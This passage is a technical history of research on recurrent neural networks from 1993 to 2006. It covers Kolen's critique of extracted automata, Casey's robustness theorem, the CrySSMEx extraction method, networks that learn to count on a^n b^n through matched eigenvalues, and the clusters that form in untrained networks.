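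## Kolen's objection to extracted automata and the replies, 1993–2006

Most trained networks of the early 1990s lacked the remedies for state drift that make a network behave more like an automaton, but researchers extracted automata from them anyway. Kolen argued in 1993 that these automata can be illusions, because hidden states that start close together may end up far apart and because researchers are free to choose what they record about a system.

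### Neighbouring states with different futures

Kolen began with the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods instead group hidden states by position, treating states in the same cell or cluster as one. Kolen thought this reasonable for feedforward networks, in which each layer keeps neighbouring points together. But a recurrent network applies its maps repeatedly, and a small difference can grow at every step. If nearby states separate exponentially fast but stay within a bounded attractor, the system is sensitive to initial conditions, which is a feature of chaos.

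Kolen's example was a network of three tanh units with no input symbols. It output A when the first unit was below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01, all with output A. After one step they had all moved to another corner of the state space, with output B, and the ball had stretched in one direction. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step. By the seventeenth step the points were spreading over a two-dimensional sheet, and by the fiftieth they covered the whole attractor. A grid cell containing the original ball would count as one state in the extracted automaton, although points in it go on to produce different outputs.

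The reason a finer grid does not help is easier to see in one of his smaller examples, the map x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Kolen cut the interval into three equal regions:

| Region | Values of x | Values after one step | Next region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | A or B |
| B | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 and 0 to 1/3 | C or A |
| C | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | B or C |

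The map is deterministic, but a machine with these three states is not, because knowing which region x is in does not determine which half of that region it is in. A cell doubles in width at each step, so one of width 1/1000 covers the whole interval after ten steps and one of width one millionth after twenty. Halving a cell's width delays this by one step. Kolen added that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

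The argument fails when the divergence never reaches the output, because by Kolen's own definition states differ only if their outputs eventually differ. Suppose the parity network with gain 2 had a second unit whose value followed the doubling map, and the output ignored that unit. The hidden states would separate chaotically, but any two with the same sign in the first unit would be the same computational state, and minimization would merge their cells. In Kolen's three-unit network the divergence does reach the output, so the argument holds there. However, that network reads no strings and has no language to recognize, so it shows that such networks exist but not how often training produces them. Blair and Pollack provide better evidence, since their networks for three of Tomita's seven training sets stayed non-regular after 10,000 epochs.

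### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead assumed that a network does perform a finite-state computation and worked out how its hidden states must then be arranged.

The assumption is that the network is robust. Tino and colleagues describe the setting. At every step the hidden state may miss its exact value by any amount up to some ε greater than zero, for example through rounding in a digital computer. Despite these errors, every string in the language must end in an accept region and every other string in a reject region. Both regions are closed, meaning that they contain their own boundaries. If a network recognizes a regular language in this way, the following holds:

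1. The state space contains a separate region for each state of the smallest automaton for the language. The regions are closed, do not overlap, and each contains at least a small ball of points.
2. From any point in a region, the network gives the same answers as the automaton does from the corresponding state.
3. If a symbol leads from an automaton state back to itself, the input map for that symbol has an attractor that represents the loop.
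4. The grid procedure extracts the correct automaton if its cells are small enough.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of Forcada's online book (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network), expresses this picture as a checkable condition. If the automaton moves from state j to state i on a symbol, the input map for that symbol must send all of region j into region i.

The fourth point follows from the first. Closed regions that do not overlap have a gap of some positive width δ between them, because the state space is bounded. A cell less than δ across cannot touch two regions, so all the reachable hidden states in it belong to the same automaton state. Whichever one the procedure keeps as the cell's representative, every transition it records is correct. With N tanh units and q intervals per unit, the longest distance within a cell is 2√N/q, so any q above 2√N/δ is enough.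 In the parity network with gain 2, errors of up to 0.26 per step leave the hidden state at least 0.45 away from zero. The gap between "even" and "odd" is therefore at least 0.9, so q = 3, which gives cells 0.67 wide, is enough.

By Casey's theorem, Kolen's argument about neighbouring states does not apply to any network that meets the robustness assumption. An error of size ε has the same effect as starting from a neighbouring state. If states arbitrarily close together could lead to different outputs, some small error would eventually produce a wrong answer, and the network would not be robust. The attractors inside the regions can still be chaotic, as in the parity network with an idle second unit.

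For a particular trained network, however, nobody knows in advance whether the assumption holds, or how wide the gaps are. Manolios and Fanelli observed that with long enough training their networks could become true finite automata because of their attractors, but Blair and Pollack's results show that long training does not guarantee this. The assumption also requires bounded errors. Maass and Sontag proved that under Gaussian noise most regular languages cannot be recognized by any network, so the theorem does not apply in that case.

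The 1996 article also included the converse result, that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. The proof of this result was faulty, and Casey replaced it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

Casey's result concerns fine grids, so it does not support reading the coarse automata of Omlin and Giles as exact descriptions of their networks. Those automata were more accurate than the networks they were extracted from.

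Kolen accepted extraction when the researcher wants only the automaton and throws the network away. In that case, he wrote, the network's actual dynamics "may be inconsequential to the final product". He compared training to the interior methods of linear programming, which reach a solution by moving through the inside of the space of allowed solutions instead of along its edges. His objection therefore applies only to those who present the automaton as an explanation of the network.

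### Stochastic machines that grow as needed

In 2005 Jacobsson reviewed extraction methods in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks: A Taxonomy and Review*. He classified them by the kind of rules they produce, how they divide the state space, how they collect hidden states, and which networks and tasks they suit. Some methods search outward from the start state, as the grid procedure does, and others run the network on sample strings and record its hidden states. Only one of the methods he covered ignored the hidden states. He argued that extraction provides a level of understanding between theorems about all recurrent networks and performance scores for a single network.

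Jacobsson (2006), in his thesis *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, followed the survey with a method of his own, CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor). Some earlier methods had already extracted machines whose transitions have probabilities. CrySSMEx produces a series of such machines, each more refined than the one before. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, describe a version that works as follows:

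1. Run the network on a set of strings and record every hidden state, input, output and next hidden state.
2. Start with a machine that has a single state, to which all transitions return.
3. Look for ambiguous states, meaning those with more than one output, or from which the same symbol leads to more than one next state.
4. Split the region of hidden states behind each ambiguous state. If the output is ambiguous, separate the hidden states by output. Otherwise separate them by next state, using the input symbol with the most uncertain result.
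5. Rebuild the machine, with the observed frequencies as probabilities.
6. Merge states if nothing in the data indicates that their future outputs could differ.
7. Repeat from step 3 until every probability is 0 or 1.

Step 6 applies Kolen's definition of a state, as far as the recorded data allow. The splits depend on what hidden states lead to, so neighbouring hidden states can belong to different machine states, and distant ones can belong to the same state.

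On the doubling map, with "lower half" and "upper half" as outputs, the first split would give two states, each followed by either one with probability 1/2. Further splits would give four states, then eight. A machine with 2ᵏ states predicts k outputs with certainty and gives even odds for every output after that. No such machine is an exact model of the map, but its probabilities show how far ahead its predictions are reliable. The splitting would go on forever with unlimited data, but with a finite recording it can stop at a deterministic machine that reproduces only that recording.

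Jacobsson tested CrySSMEx on a chaotic system, a network trained on n a's followed by n b's, and a network with about 1,000 units. Jacobsson and colleagues later applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that had learned to predict the next word in sentences built from 30 words. In training, words for men appeared only as objects and words for women only as subjects. They then recorded the network on 200 new sentences with these roles reversed, such as "boys that see girl like woman". The network's predictions were all grammatical.

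The first machine had one state, the second five and the third seven. In the five-state machine, the word "woman" led with probability 0.04 to a state that predicts the end of the sentence. The network makes that prediction only where the sentence can end, but the five-state machine does not distinguish a noun inside the relative clause from a noun at the end of the sentence. A probability between 0 and 1 can therefore mean that the machine is still too coarse, even when the network is consistent.

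Missing data also make it hard to decide which states to merge. If a transition from a state never occurs in the recording, that state may look equivalent to two others that differ from each other. The original CrySSMEx merged states only if they were equivalent to exactly the same set of states. Jacobsson and colleagues instead merged all states linked by a chain of equivalences. This worked in their experiments, but a single state without outgoing transitions would have reduced the machine back to one state.

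### One rotating point, two kinds of grammar

Kolen developed his other argument with Pollack, who had conjectured in 1991 that a network's attractor and the way the decision boundary cuts it determine the class of the network's language. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993), Kolen and Pollack report that after many attempts to match dynamics to language classes, they gave up the assumption that a physical system has an intrinsic language class. They called the problem the observers' paradox.

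Their example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the point is in the right half of the circle and l if it is in the left half. A run of r's followed by a run of l's counts as one sentence.

Suppose the point moves 0.15 of a turn between observations and starts 0.02 of a turn into the right half. It is in the right half at 0.02, 0.17, 0.32 and 0.47, and in the left half at 0.62, 0.77 and 0.92. The next observation is at 0.07, and the record continues:

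rrrrlll rrrllll rrrlll rrrrlll …

There are three different sentences, and in each the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. This holds at any speed, because both halves take the same time to cross. Half a turn takes 1/(2 × 0.15), or about 3.3 observations, so each run has three or four symbols. At a tenth of the speed, each run has 33 or 34.

A point with a fixed speed produces at most three sentences, and any finite set of sentences is a regular language. Kolen and Pollack go beyond regular languages by pooling the sentences of points with many different speeds, much as linguists derive a language from the speech of many people. The pooled language contains n r's followed by n − 1, n or n + 1 l's, for every n. It is context-free but not regular, for the same reason as the language of n a's followed by n b's.

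If the observer instead divides the circle into three equal parts, r, c and l, each sentence has three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. The motion is the same, but the pooled language is now context-sensitive, and no machine with a single stack can recognize it. Even with two regions, the observer can get a context-sensitive language by defining a sentence as a run of r's, a run of l's and another run of r's.

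Kolen and Pollack also replaced the population with a single point whose speed drifts slowly under the control of a chaotic variable. When they plotted the length of each run of r's against the length of the following run of l's, the points fell along a diagonal for runs of up to several hundred symbols. A regular language would give only horizontal or vertical lines. But this evidence requires extrapolation. A finite automaton can be built to reproduce any finite recording, and the runs can grow without limit only if the speed comes arbitrarily close to zero.

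### When the task fixes the output

The rotating point has no task, so nothing determines the right way to observe it. But when researchers train a network to recognize a language, they first fix the alphabet, the string boundaries, the output unit and the acceptance threshold. With these fixed, the trained network accepts a definite set of strings, and that set belongs to a definite class of languages whether or not anyone extracts an automaton.

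Turning the rotating point into a recognizer tests this. The point starts at 0.02, each symbol a moves it by a fixed fraction of a turn, and the recognizer accepts the string if the point ends in the right half. If the fraction is 0.15, the point returns to its start after 20 symbols and three full turns, and the smallest automaton for the language has 20 states. If the fraction is irrational, the point never returns to its start, and no finite automaton can recognize the language. A finite automaton that reads only a's must eventually repeat its answers with some period p, but the point, checked every p symbols, would eventually land in the other half. In both cases, the answer does not depend on the observer.

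The speed of the rotation determines the class here, and no finite-precision measurement of the speed could show which class it is. The recognizer with an irrational fraction also violates Casey's assumption, because a rotation never corrects an error.

Blair and Pollack's test for regularity also leaves the observer little freedom. It starts from the network's own boundary between acceptance and rejection, and the experimenter chooses only the resolution of the grid. The observers' paradox therefore does not make the class of the language arbitrary for networks with a fixed output.

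Part of Kolen's argument still holds. A network's computational class depends on both its hidden-state dynamics and its output, so it cannot be determined from a picture of the attractor alone. For example, in the parity network with gain 0.9, moving the output threshold from 0 to 0.01 increases the smallest automaton from two states to 69. Researchers who choose the number of clusters by eye can also change the apparent number of states without changing the network.

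The choice also arises when a task does not specify how to divide the outputs into symbols, because CrySSMEx needs this division as an input. For the sentence network, Jacobsson and colleagues took the most active of the 30 output units and sorted its word into one of five classes, such as noun or plural verb. The same network could have given a larger machine if every word had its own symbol. In his thesis, Jacobsson listed finding the division automatically among the steps still needed for a truly parameter-free version of CrySSMEx.

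## Networks that count by oscillating, 1995–2003

When a task fixes the alphabet and the output, a trained network recognizes a definite language, which need not be regular. The simplest non-regular language to try is aⁿbⁿ, n a's followed by n b's. Recognizing it takes only a counter that goes up with every a and down with every b, not a full stack. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained very small networks on this language. They expected one of the two hidden units to act as the counter, but both oscillated.

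### Twenty small networks

Each network was a simple recurrent network with two hidden units, trained to predict the next symbol in a continuous stream of strings. A network cannot predict when the first b of a string will come, but after that b it can predict the n − 1 remaining b's and the a that opens the next string. The training set held 356 strings with n from 1 to 11, mostly short ones (129 strings had n = 1 and only seven had n = 11). Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks with backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network over its recent steps (eight in this case) and computes the gradient through all of them. They tested the networks on every n up to 30.

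| Inputs seen | Results among the 20 networks |
|---|---|
| 1 million | nine correct up to n = 7, one up to n = 11 |
| 2 million | four correct up to n = 12, one up to n = 18 |
| 3 million | none correct beyond n = 11 |

The remaining networks had learned to repeat their input, predicting a after a and b after b. During the third million, many of the networks that had generalized went back to repeating their input. Further groups of 20 networks gave nearly the same figures, and each group had at least one network that reached about 18. The paper's discussion gives 21 for the best network. Wiles and Elman got a network to count to n = 85 by making small changes to its recurrent weights by hand.

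A network that only repeats its input scores well on this task, because it makes just two wrong predictions per string, at the first b and at the a that follows the last b. On Wiles and Elman's training set it would predict 69% of the symbols correctly. A network that counted perfectly but always guessed a while reading a's would get 84.5%, because it would still miss every first b. In *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, Zuidema recalls training a network in 1999 on strings with n between 3 and 13. It had only learned to repeat its input, but it seemed to do well because this was correct some 85% of the time. For years he distrusted papers that reported only the average accuracy of next-symbol prediction. Wiles and Elman's measure, the largest n at which a network gets every predictable symbol right, avoids this problem.

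### One unit under a constant input

While a network reads a run of a's, its input stays the same and acts as part of the bias. Wiles and Elman therefore looked at a single logistic unit with a connection to itself:

h → 1/(1 + e^−(wh + b))

A sigmoid unit with self-weight w = 10 and bias b = −5 has three fixed points, at 0.5 and at about 0.007 and 0.993. The slope at a fixed point h is w·h(1 − h), which is 2.5 at 0.5 and about 0.07 at the other two. States above 0.5 therefore converge to 0.993, and states below it converge to 0.007. Such a unit can store one bit, as the parity network did, but it cannot count, because after a few steps all states that started above 0.5 are nearly the same.

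A negative weight turns the curve round, so that a high value produces a low one and a low value a high one. Wiles and Elman write that the fixed points stay as before, but a falling curve can cross the line y = h only once. With w = −10 and b = 5 the only fixed point is 0.5, and the two outer values form a limit cycle. The state now jumps from one side of 0.5 to the other at every step, and the slope there, w/4, determines whether the jumps grow or shrink:

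| Step | w = −3, b = 1.5 | w = −10, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

In the left-hand column, the state gets closer to 0.5 with every symbol, so its distance from 0.5 depends on how many symbols the unit has read. In the right-hand column, the state moves away from 0.5, and the closer it starts, the longer it takes to get far from it. Together, these two behaviours can count up and then down. In the trained network, one hidden unit counted up while the network read a's, and the other counted down while it read b's. The active unit pushed the idle one onto the flat part of its activation curve, where its value hardly changed. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

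Each count has its own value, at least in exact arithmetic, because the distance from the fixed point shrinks at every a. Their claim that nobody could read the current count off the hidden state is therefore too strong, though the network has no unit that rises by a fixed amount with each a.

### Contraction matched by expansion

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, explained the mechanism by linearizing the two input maps. The map for a has a stable fixed point p, and the map for b has a saddle point q. As Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, restate the result, a network counts well under two conditions:

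1. The largest eigenvalue at p and the largest eigenvalue at q are reciprocals, so that their product is 1.
2. The point p lies on the line along which q attracts.

Suppose the eigenvalues are −0.6 and −1.6, and measure distances so that the state starts at 1 from p. After n a's its displacement from p is (−0.6)ⁿ. The first b carries the state across to the neighbourhood of q, because the map for b contracts strongly along the line that joins p and q. The small displacement survives in the direction in which q repels, apart from a constant factor that makes no difference here, and every b multiplies it by −1.6. After n b's it is

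(−0.6)ⁿ × (−1.6)ⁿ = 0.96ⁿ

The signs cancel, so the state always ends on the same side of q. An output boundary on that side can switch the prediction from b to a.

| n | Displacement after n a's | Displacement after n b's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.078 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.0060 | 0.66 |
| 17 | −0.00017 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 0.0000017 | 0.35 |

If the boundary is at 0.5, the network is right up to n = 16. At n = 17 the state falls just short of the boundary on the last b, and the network predicts another b. Lowering the boundary allows larger n, but only up to about 26. Two b's before the end, the state is on the same side of q at 1/1.6², or 0.39, of its final distance from q, and it must not reach the boundary then, so the boundary must lie above about 0.35.

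With eigenvalues of 0.6 and 1.6, the state would stay on one side of q. One b before the end it would already have reached 0.62 of its final distance, the boundary would have to lie above 0.58, and the network would fail after n = 13. Oscillation therefore leaves more room for a mismatch. In *Representation Beyond Finite States* (2001), Wiles, Blair and Bodén report that networks with positive eigenvalues, which they call monotonic, usually generalize less well. Their smaller margin for a mismatch may be part of the reason.

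The second condition is just as important, because if p lies off the line by a small amount s in the direction in which q repels, each b multiplies s as well as the displacement that holds the count. After n b's the error is 1.6ⁿs in size. For s = 0.001 this is 0.11 at n = 10 and 1.15 at n = 15, which is larger than the signal.

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a forerunner of the 1999 analysis, compares four networks of the same design:

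| Behaviour | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product | Largest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monotonic | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | 8 |
| monotonic | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 7 |
| oscillating | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 | 16 |
| oscillating | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | 25 |

The first network had no repelling point, so its second eigenvalue comes from the point where the state moved least. This sample had only four networks. Bodén and Blair later checked both conditions on 60 oscillating networks, all second-order networks of Pollack's type trained on strings with n up to 10. The average eigenvalues were −0.68 and −1.42, with an average product of 0.96, and p lay on the attracting line to within two decimal places. After further training, the oscillating networks counted to 18.9 on average and to 29 at best.

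Even a perfect match would not let a network count without limit. With an eigenvalue of −0.7, the displacement after 100 a's is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its starting size, close to the limit of 64-bit floating-point precision. Wiles and colleagues cite networks with linear hidden units that Hölldobler, Kalinke and Lehmann built by hand in 1997. Those networks can handle strings of any length, but only with unlimited precision. The parentheses recognizer, which halves and doubles a number, has the same limitation.

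### A solution next to a bifurcation

*Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning* (Tonkes, Blair and Wiles, 1998) summarizes an earlier study in which Tonkes and Wiles trained 100 networks on this task. Only 13 ever predicted all the strings up to n = 12, and none of those did so more than 20 times during training, so gradient descent rarely found the solution and quickly lost it.

Bodén, Wiles and colleagues, in *Learning to predict a context-free language* (1999), traced the problem to the eigenvalue −1, where damped oscillation turns into growing oscillation. They counted how many steps a single unit takes to settle for different self-weights and biases. A network needs many steps to process long strings, and the count is high only in a narrow ridge along this bifurcation. The unit that counts a's must therefore lie close to the bifurcation on one side, and the unit that counts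 b's close to it on the other. The error gradient is large and irregular near the bifurcation. In a typical run, the weights moved smoothly towards the ridge, fluctuated wildly once they reached it, and then made a large jump out of the region.

Bodén and colleagues tried many training settings. On average, about 20% of the networks succeeded. With the best setting, which used only strings no longer than the number of steps the network was unrolled for, 60% did. Success was much rarer when they unrolled the network for only five steps. They analysed about 200 successful networks. All of them oscillated and had the same solution, except that in some the two hidden units were swapped or a unit's activation was flipped.

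Tonkes and colleagues tried to make learning easier by copying some weights from a successful network and keeping them fixed. The effects were erratic:

| Weights held fixed | Networks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| none (the earlier study) | 13% |
| output weights | 52% |
| output weights and each hidden unit's weight to itself | 96% |
| output weights and all recurrent weights | 0% |

Tonkes and colleagues suggest that the last result occurs because fixing the weights blocks the path that training has to take, even though those weights come from a working network and leave less to learn. The connections between the hidden units also set the starting point for the second unit's oscillation, and Bodén and colleagues found that a small change to one of these connections greatly altered the size of the oscillation's steps. When they adjusted three related weights together by hand, one test network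 became much more stable.

Tonkes and colleagues then replaced gradient descent with hill-climbing. At each step the program added a little random noise to every weight and kept the new weights if the network could now process longer strings, or the same strings with a smaller error on the next one. Of 50 runs, 18 reached n = 12. The largest n they found was 53. Networks often improved by several lengths in a single step, in one case from 33 to 45, although the program rewarded progress only on the next string.

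The hill-climbing program also found different solutions from gradient descent, which seldom found good monotonic counters. Two positive self-weights always gave a monotonic network, and 11 of the 13 runs that ended with them succeeded. Two negative self-weights always gave an oscillating network, and only six of the 21 runs that ended with them succeeded. The finding that networks count by oscillating is therefore partly a result of training them by gradient descent. A monotonic network needs a closer match between its eigenvalues, and a program that selects networks directly by how far they count may be better at producing one.

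### Several counts at once

The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is context-sensitive, and a single stack cannot handle it, because checking the b's against the a's uses up the stored count. A recurrent network can count down and up at the same time. Wiles and colleagues describe how second-order networks with two hidden units learned this task in experiments by Bodén and Wiles. In one network the eigenvalues were:

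| Input | Counts down the previous symbol | Counts up its own |
|---|---|---|
| a | – | −0.725 |
| b | −1.42 | −0.762 |
| c | −1.34 | – |

The map for b expands along one direction, which counts down the a's, and contracts along another, which records the number of b's for the c's to count down. Multiplying each contraction rate by the matching expansion rate gives about 1.03 (−0.725 × −1.42) and 1.02 (−0.762 × −1.34). Chalup and Blair used hill-climbing to teach the same task to a simple recurrent network with three hidden units, which gradient descent apparently could not do. These networks use the same mechanism for a context-free language and this context-sensitive one, although the second requires a more powerful machine in the Chomsky hierarchy.

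Balanced parentheses are harder in a different way, because the count can rise again after it has started to fall. The state must be able to move from near q back to near p without losing the count. This also requires q to lie on the line along which the map for a contracts fastest, a condition that mirrors the second one above. In *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language*, the network that had learned aⁿbⁿ up to n = 16 also correctly predicted the end of strings such as aabaabbb, although it had not been trained on such strings. Bodén and Blair trained 300 networks on balanced parentheses from random weights, and none succeeded. When they started from networks that could already handle aⁿbⁿ, 11 of 40 learned to predict the end of all 20 test strings.

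Five of these 11 used a method that simple recurrent networks of this size never found. The state spiralled in towards a fixed point as the network read a's, then spiralled out in the opposite direction around a second, nearby fixed point as it read b's, instead of jumping from side to side. The eigenvalues of such maps are complex numbers, whose angle gives the rotation per symbol (about 60 degrees on average) and whose size gives the contraction or expansion. A simple recurrent network with two units cannot do this because its two maps share the same recurrent weights and so rotate in the same direction. The spiralling networks did worse than the oscillating ones, although the spiral seems better suited to parentheses, since the state after aaaabb is almost the same as after aa and does not have to cross between two regions. They reached n = 12.6 on average on aⁿbⁿ and got 52 of 100 further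 strings of parentheses right, against 78 for the oscillating networks. The average sizes of their eigenvalues were 0.97 and 1.27, whose product is much further from 1 than that of the oscillating networks.

Bodén and Blair compared these learned counters with the stack that Siegelmann and Sontag had used to show that recurrent networks with unlimited precision can do anything a Turing machine can. That stack is a single number z. If it only ever holds one kind of symbol, adding a symbol and removing one are the maps

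add: z → (z + 1)/4  remove: z → 4z − 1

Both maps have a fixed point at 1/3, with slopes of exactly 1/4 and 4. The slopes are again reciprocal, but here the state does not oscillate. Training therefore approximated a construction that theorists had designed exactly.

A counter is enough for one kind of bracket, but a mirror-image language such as the palindromes requires the network to remember which symbols it has seen. To check that aaabb is followed by bbaaa, a network must keep the count of a's while it counts the b's up and down. *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting* (Rodriguez and Wiles, 1997) showed that a network could learn a simple palindrome language by copying and storing counts in this way. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) extended this to more languages. Some of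 its networks had something like an explicit store. In others, the stored count only slightly displaced the trajectory, and later symbols enlarged the displacement until it affected the output.

*Dynamical Insight into Structure in Connectionist Models* (Tabor, 2009) describes a 2003 network designed for languages with several kinds of dependency. It has two linear hidden units, and each input symbol sets the factor by which their values shrink or grow and the amount by which they shift. Shrinking records the depth of nesting, as before. The shift moves the state into one of several branches of a fractal, and the branch records which kind of phrase is open at that depth. Three more units detect the branch and so determine which symbols may come next.

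Tabor trained this network by hill-climbing on every sentence of up to nine words from a small context-free grammar, which limited nesting to two levels. The network then made almost no errors on sentences of 10 to 15 words, which had up to four levels. Early in training, every symbol moved the state by a step of fixed size. Contraction and expansion developed later, and the depth the network could handle then grew gradually. The design made the result more likely, because Tabor used the smallest number of units he knew could solve the task and fixed the connections between the two hidden units at zero. He acknowledges that the number of units may have helped the network generalize.

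### Counting with a memory cell

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) can count without fixed points. An LSTM has memory cells to which it can add a number at each step, and learned gates control what enters and leaves each cell. A cell that keeps its old value in full, adds 1 for each *a* and subtracts 1 for each *b* is a counter. Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), reported that LSTMs did better on context-free benchmarks than earlier networks, including some with specially designed or hardwired parts.

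They also believed that LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Chalup and Blair had published their results in 1999, so the claim holds only if learning the language means generalizing far beyond the training strings. *Learning Context Sensitive Languages* (2002) takes that view and says that earlier networks succeeded on small training sets but did not extract the general rules. It trained LSTMs with a method based on Kalman filters, and they handled strings with n of 1,000 and more.

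The LSTM's cell has a slope of 1, so it neither shrinks nor enlarges errors, and neighbouring counts stay a full step apart however long the string. In an oscillating network, the gap between neighbouring counts shrinks with every a, so a tiny amount of noise can confuse them. The LSTM can still miscount. If its steps up and down differ by 0.1%, the count will be off by half a step after 500 a's and 500 b's. The cell must also be able to hold arbitrarily large numbers, which units with a squashing function cannot do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, later turned this difference between bounded and unbounded units into a general result about which architectures can count.

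### Did the networks learn a context-free language?

Every oscillating network failed beyond some n, so strictly speaking none of them learned aⁿbⁿ. With noise they could not have learned it, because Maass and Orponen proved that noisy networks with a bounded state space can recognize only regular languages. Wiles and colleagues accept this, but argue that the class of a language is a poor guide to what a network has learned. In an example they borrow from Savitch, the strings with an odd number of a's and at most 10¹⁰ symbols form a finite set, but the easiest way to describe them is with the infinite language of all strings with an odd number of a's. Likewise, a network that handles aⁿbⁿ up to n = 49 matches a finite automaton with about 100 states, but two maps with matching rates of contraction and expansion describe it much more briefly. They call data of this kind "essentially context-free".

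Their main evidence is generalization. An automaton with a separate state for each count in the training strings has no states for longer ones, so it cannot explain why a network trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 11 is also correct at n = 18. The transfer to parentheses is stronger evidence because both the length and the order of the symbols are new to the network. A mechanism that moves the network's state inward for each a and outward for each b can process aabaabbb, but a stored list of counts for aⁿbⁿ cannot.

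Calling the networks context-free, however, overstates how well they generalize. The training strings do not require the product of the eigenvalues to be exactly 1. Values of 0.96 or 1.03 are good enough for strings up to n = 11, so training does not push the product closer to 1. The networks fall between a grammar for aⁿbⁿ, which handles every n, and an automaton built from the training strings, which fails at n = 12. The eigenvalues and the position of the output boundary predict roughly where in this range a given network will begin to fail.

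Tabor defends the idealization by comparing it with Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker manages in practice. People find sentences with more than about three levels of nesting very hard. A stack-based theory has to explain this by limiting the stack to three or four items, and Tabor finds no good reason for that particular limit. If a brain instead stored depth on ever finer scales, noise of a fixed size would make errors grow roughly exponentially with depth, which agrees with the human difficulty he reports.

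Tabor suggests that the perfectly matched weights act as an attractor for learning, so that training approaches the context-free solution even if it never reaches it. In his experiments, networks trained on different small samples did converge on the same infinite-state behaviour. But he trained them by hill-climbing, which never accepts a worse set of weights. In Wiles and Elman's experiments, gradient descent moved networks away from the solution. During the third million inputs, every network that could count beyond the training strings lost that ability.

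## Structure in untrained networks, 1994–2004

A network that counts needs closely matched rates of contraction and expansion, which random weights almost never provide. Clusters of hidden states form much more easily. Since 1989, researchers had taken clusters that matched the nodes of a grammar as a sign that the network had learned the grammar. Kolen then found similar clusters in networks with random weights. By 2004, others had worked out which clusters such networks form and how well those clusters predict the next symbol.

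### Clusters without training

In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) used the Reber grammar, on which Cleeremans and colleagues had trained their three-unit network. He built a simple recurrent network with two logistic hidden units and drew the recurrent weights and the shift for each letter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without training the network, he ran it on every Reber string of up to eight letters.

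The hidden states formed clusters according to the last two letters of the string. In the Reber grammar those two letters determine the node. For example, an S after a T or another S leads to node 1, while an S after an X leads to node 5. The clusters therefore lined up with the nodes, although the network had never received an error signal. Pollack's type of network, which has a separate random matrix for each letter, produced clusters with different shapes in the same order. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery credited to training was "a property independent of its training". He also noted that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had published a cluster diagram of an untrained network in 1988, in which the hidden states grouped by the most recent letter.

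Kolen's conclusion goes a little too far. Node 2 of the grammar can follow a P, a T or an X, and in his diagram these cases lie in separate branches. In the trained three-unit network, the states for a node formed one group regardless of the letter the network had just read. Random weights do not explain that grouping, so training must have brought the states together. The 15-unit network, which had several clusters per node, is closer to what random weights give. Kolen noted that an output layer can always attach the same label to several separate regions, so such a network could learn to predict well without changing its hidden states much.

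The experiment also shows that the Reber grammar is a weak test of long memory. The network of Cleeremans and colleagues predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters, but remembering two letters is enough to do this.

In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), Christiansen and Chater trained simple recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in languages with increasingly complex recursion, hoping to explain why people handle only limited nesting. They applied discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate known categories, to the hidden states before and after training. Some of the useful organization was there before training. They named this the architectural bias of recurrent networks but did not explain it.

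### Why recent symbols determine the hidden state

The explanation is the property of contractions that also produces fractal state sets. Let every input map be a contraction with factor L, and let D be the diameter of the state space. Two strings that share their last k symbols have hidden states at most D apart when the shared part begins, and each shared symbol multiplies that distance by at most L. At the end it is at most

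Lᵏ D

For L = 0.4, k = 5 and D = 2 (the range of one tanh unit), this bound is 0.4⁵ × 2, or about 0.02. After five shared symbols, the two states are therefore within about 1% of the width of the state space of each other, whatever came before. After ten, the bound is about 0.0002.

A single tanh unit shows the clusters that result. Let the symbol a apply x → tanh(0.4x + 0.5) and the symbol b apply x → tanh(0.4x − 0.5), starting at 0. After any string of two or more symbols, x lies in one of four ranges:

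| Last two symbols | Range of x |
|---|---|
| aa | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| ba | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| ab | −0.38 to −0.24 |
| bb | −0.64 to −0.53 |

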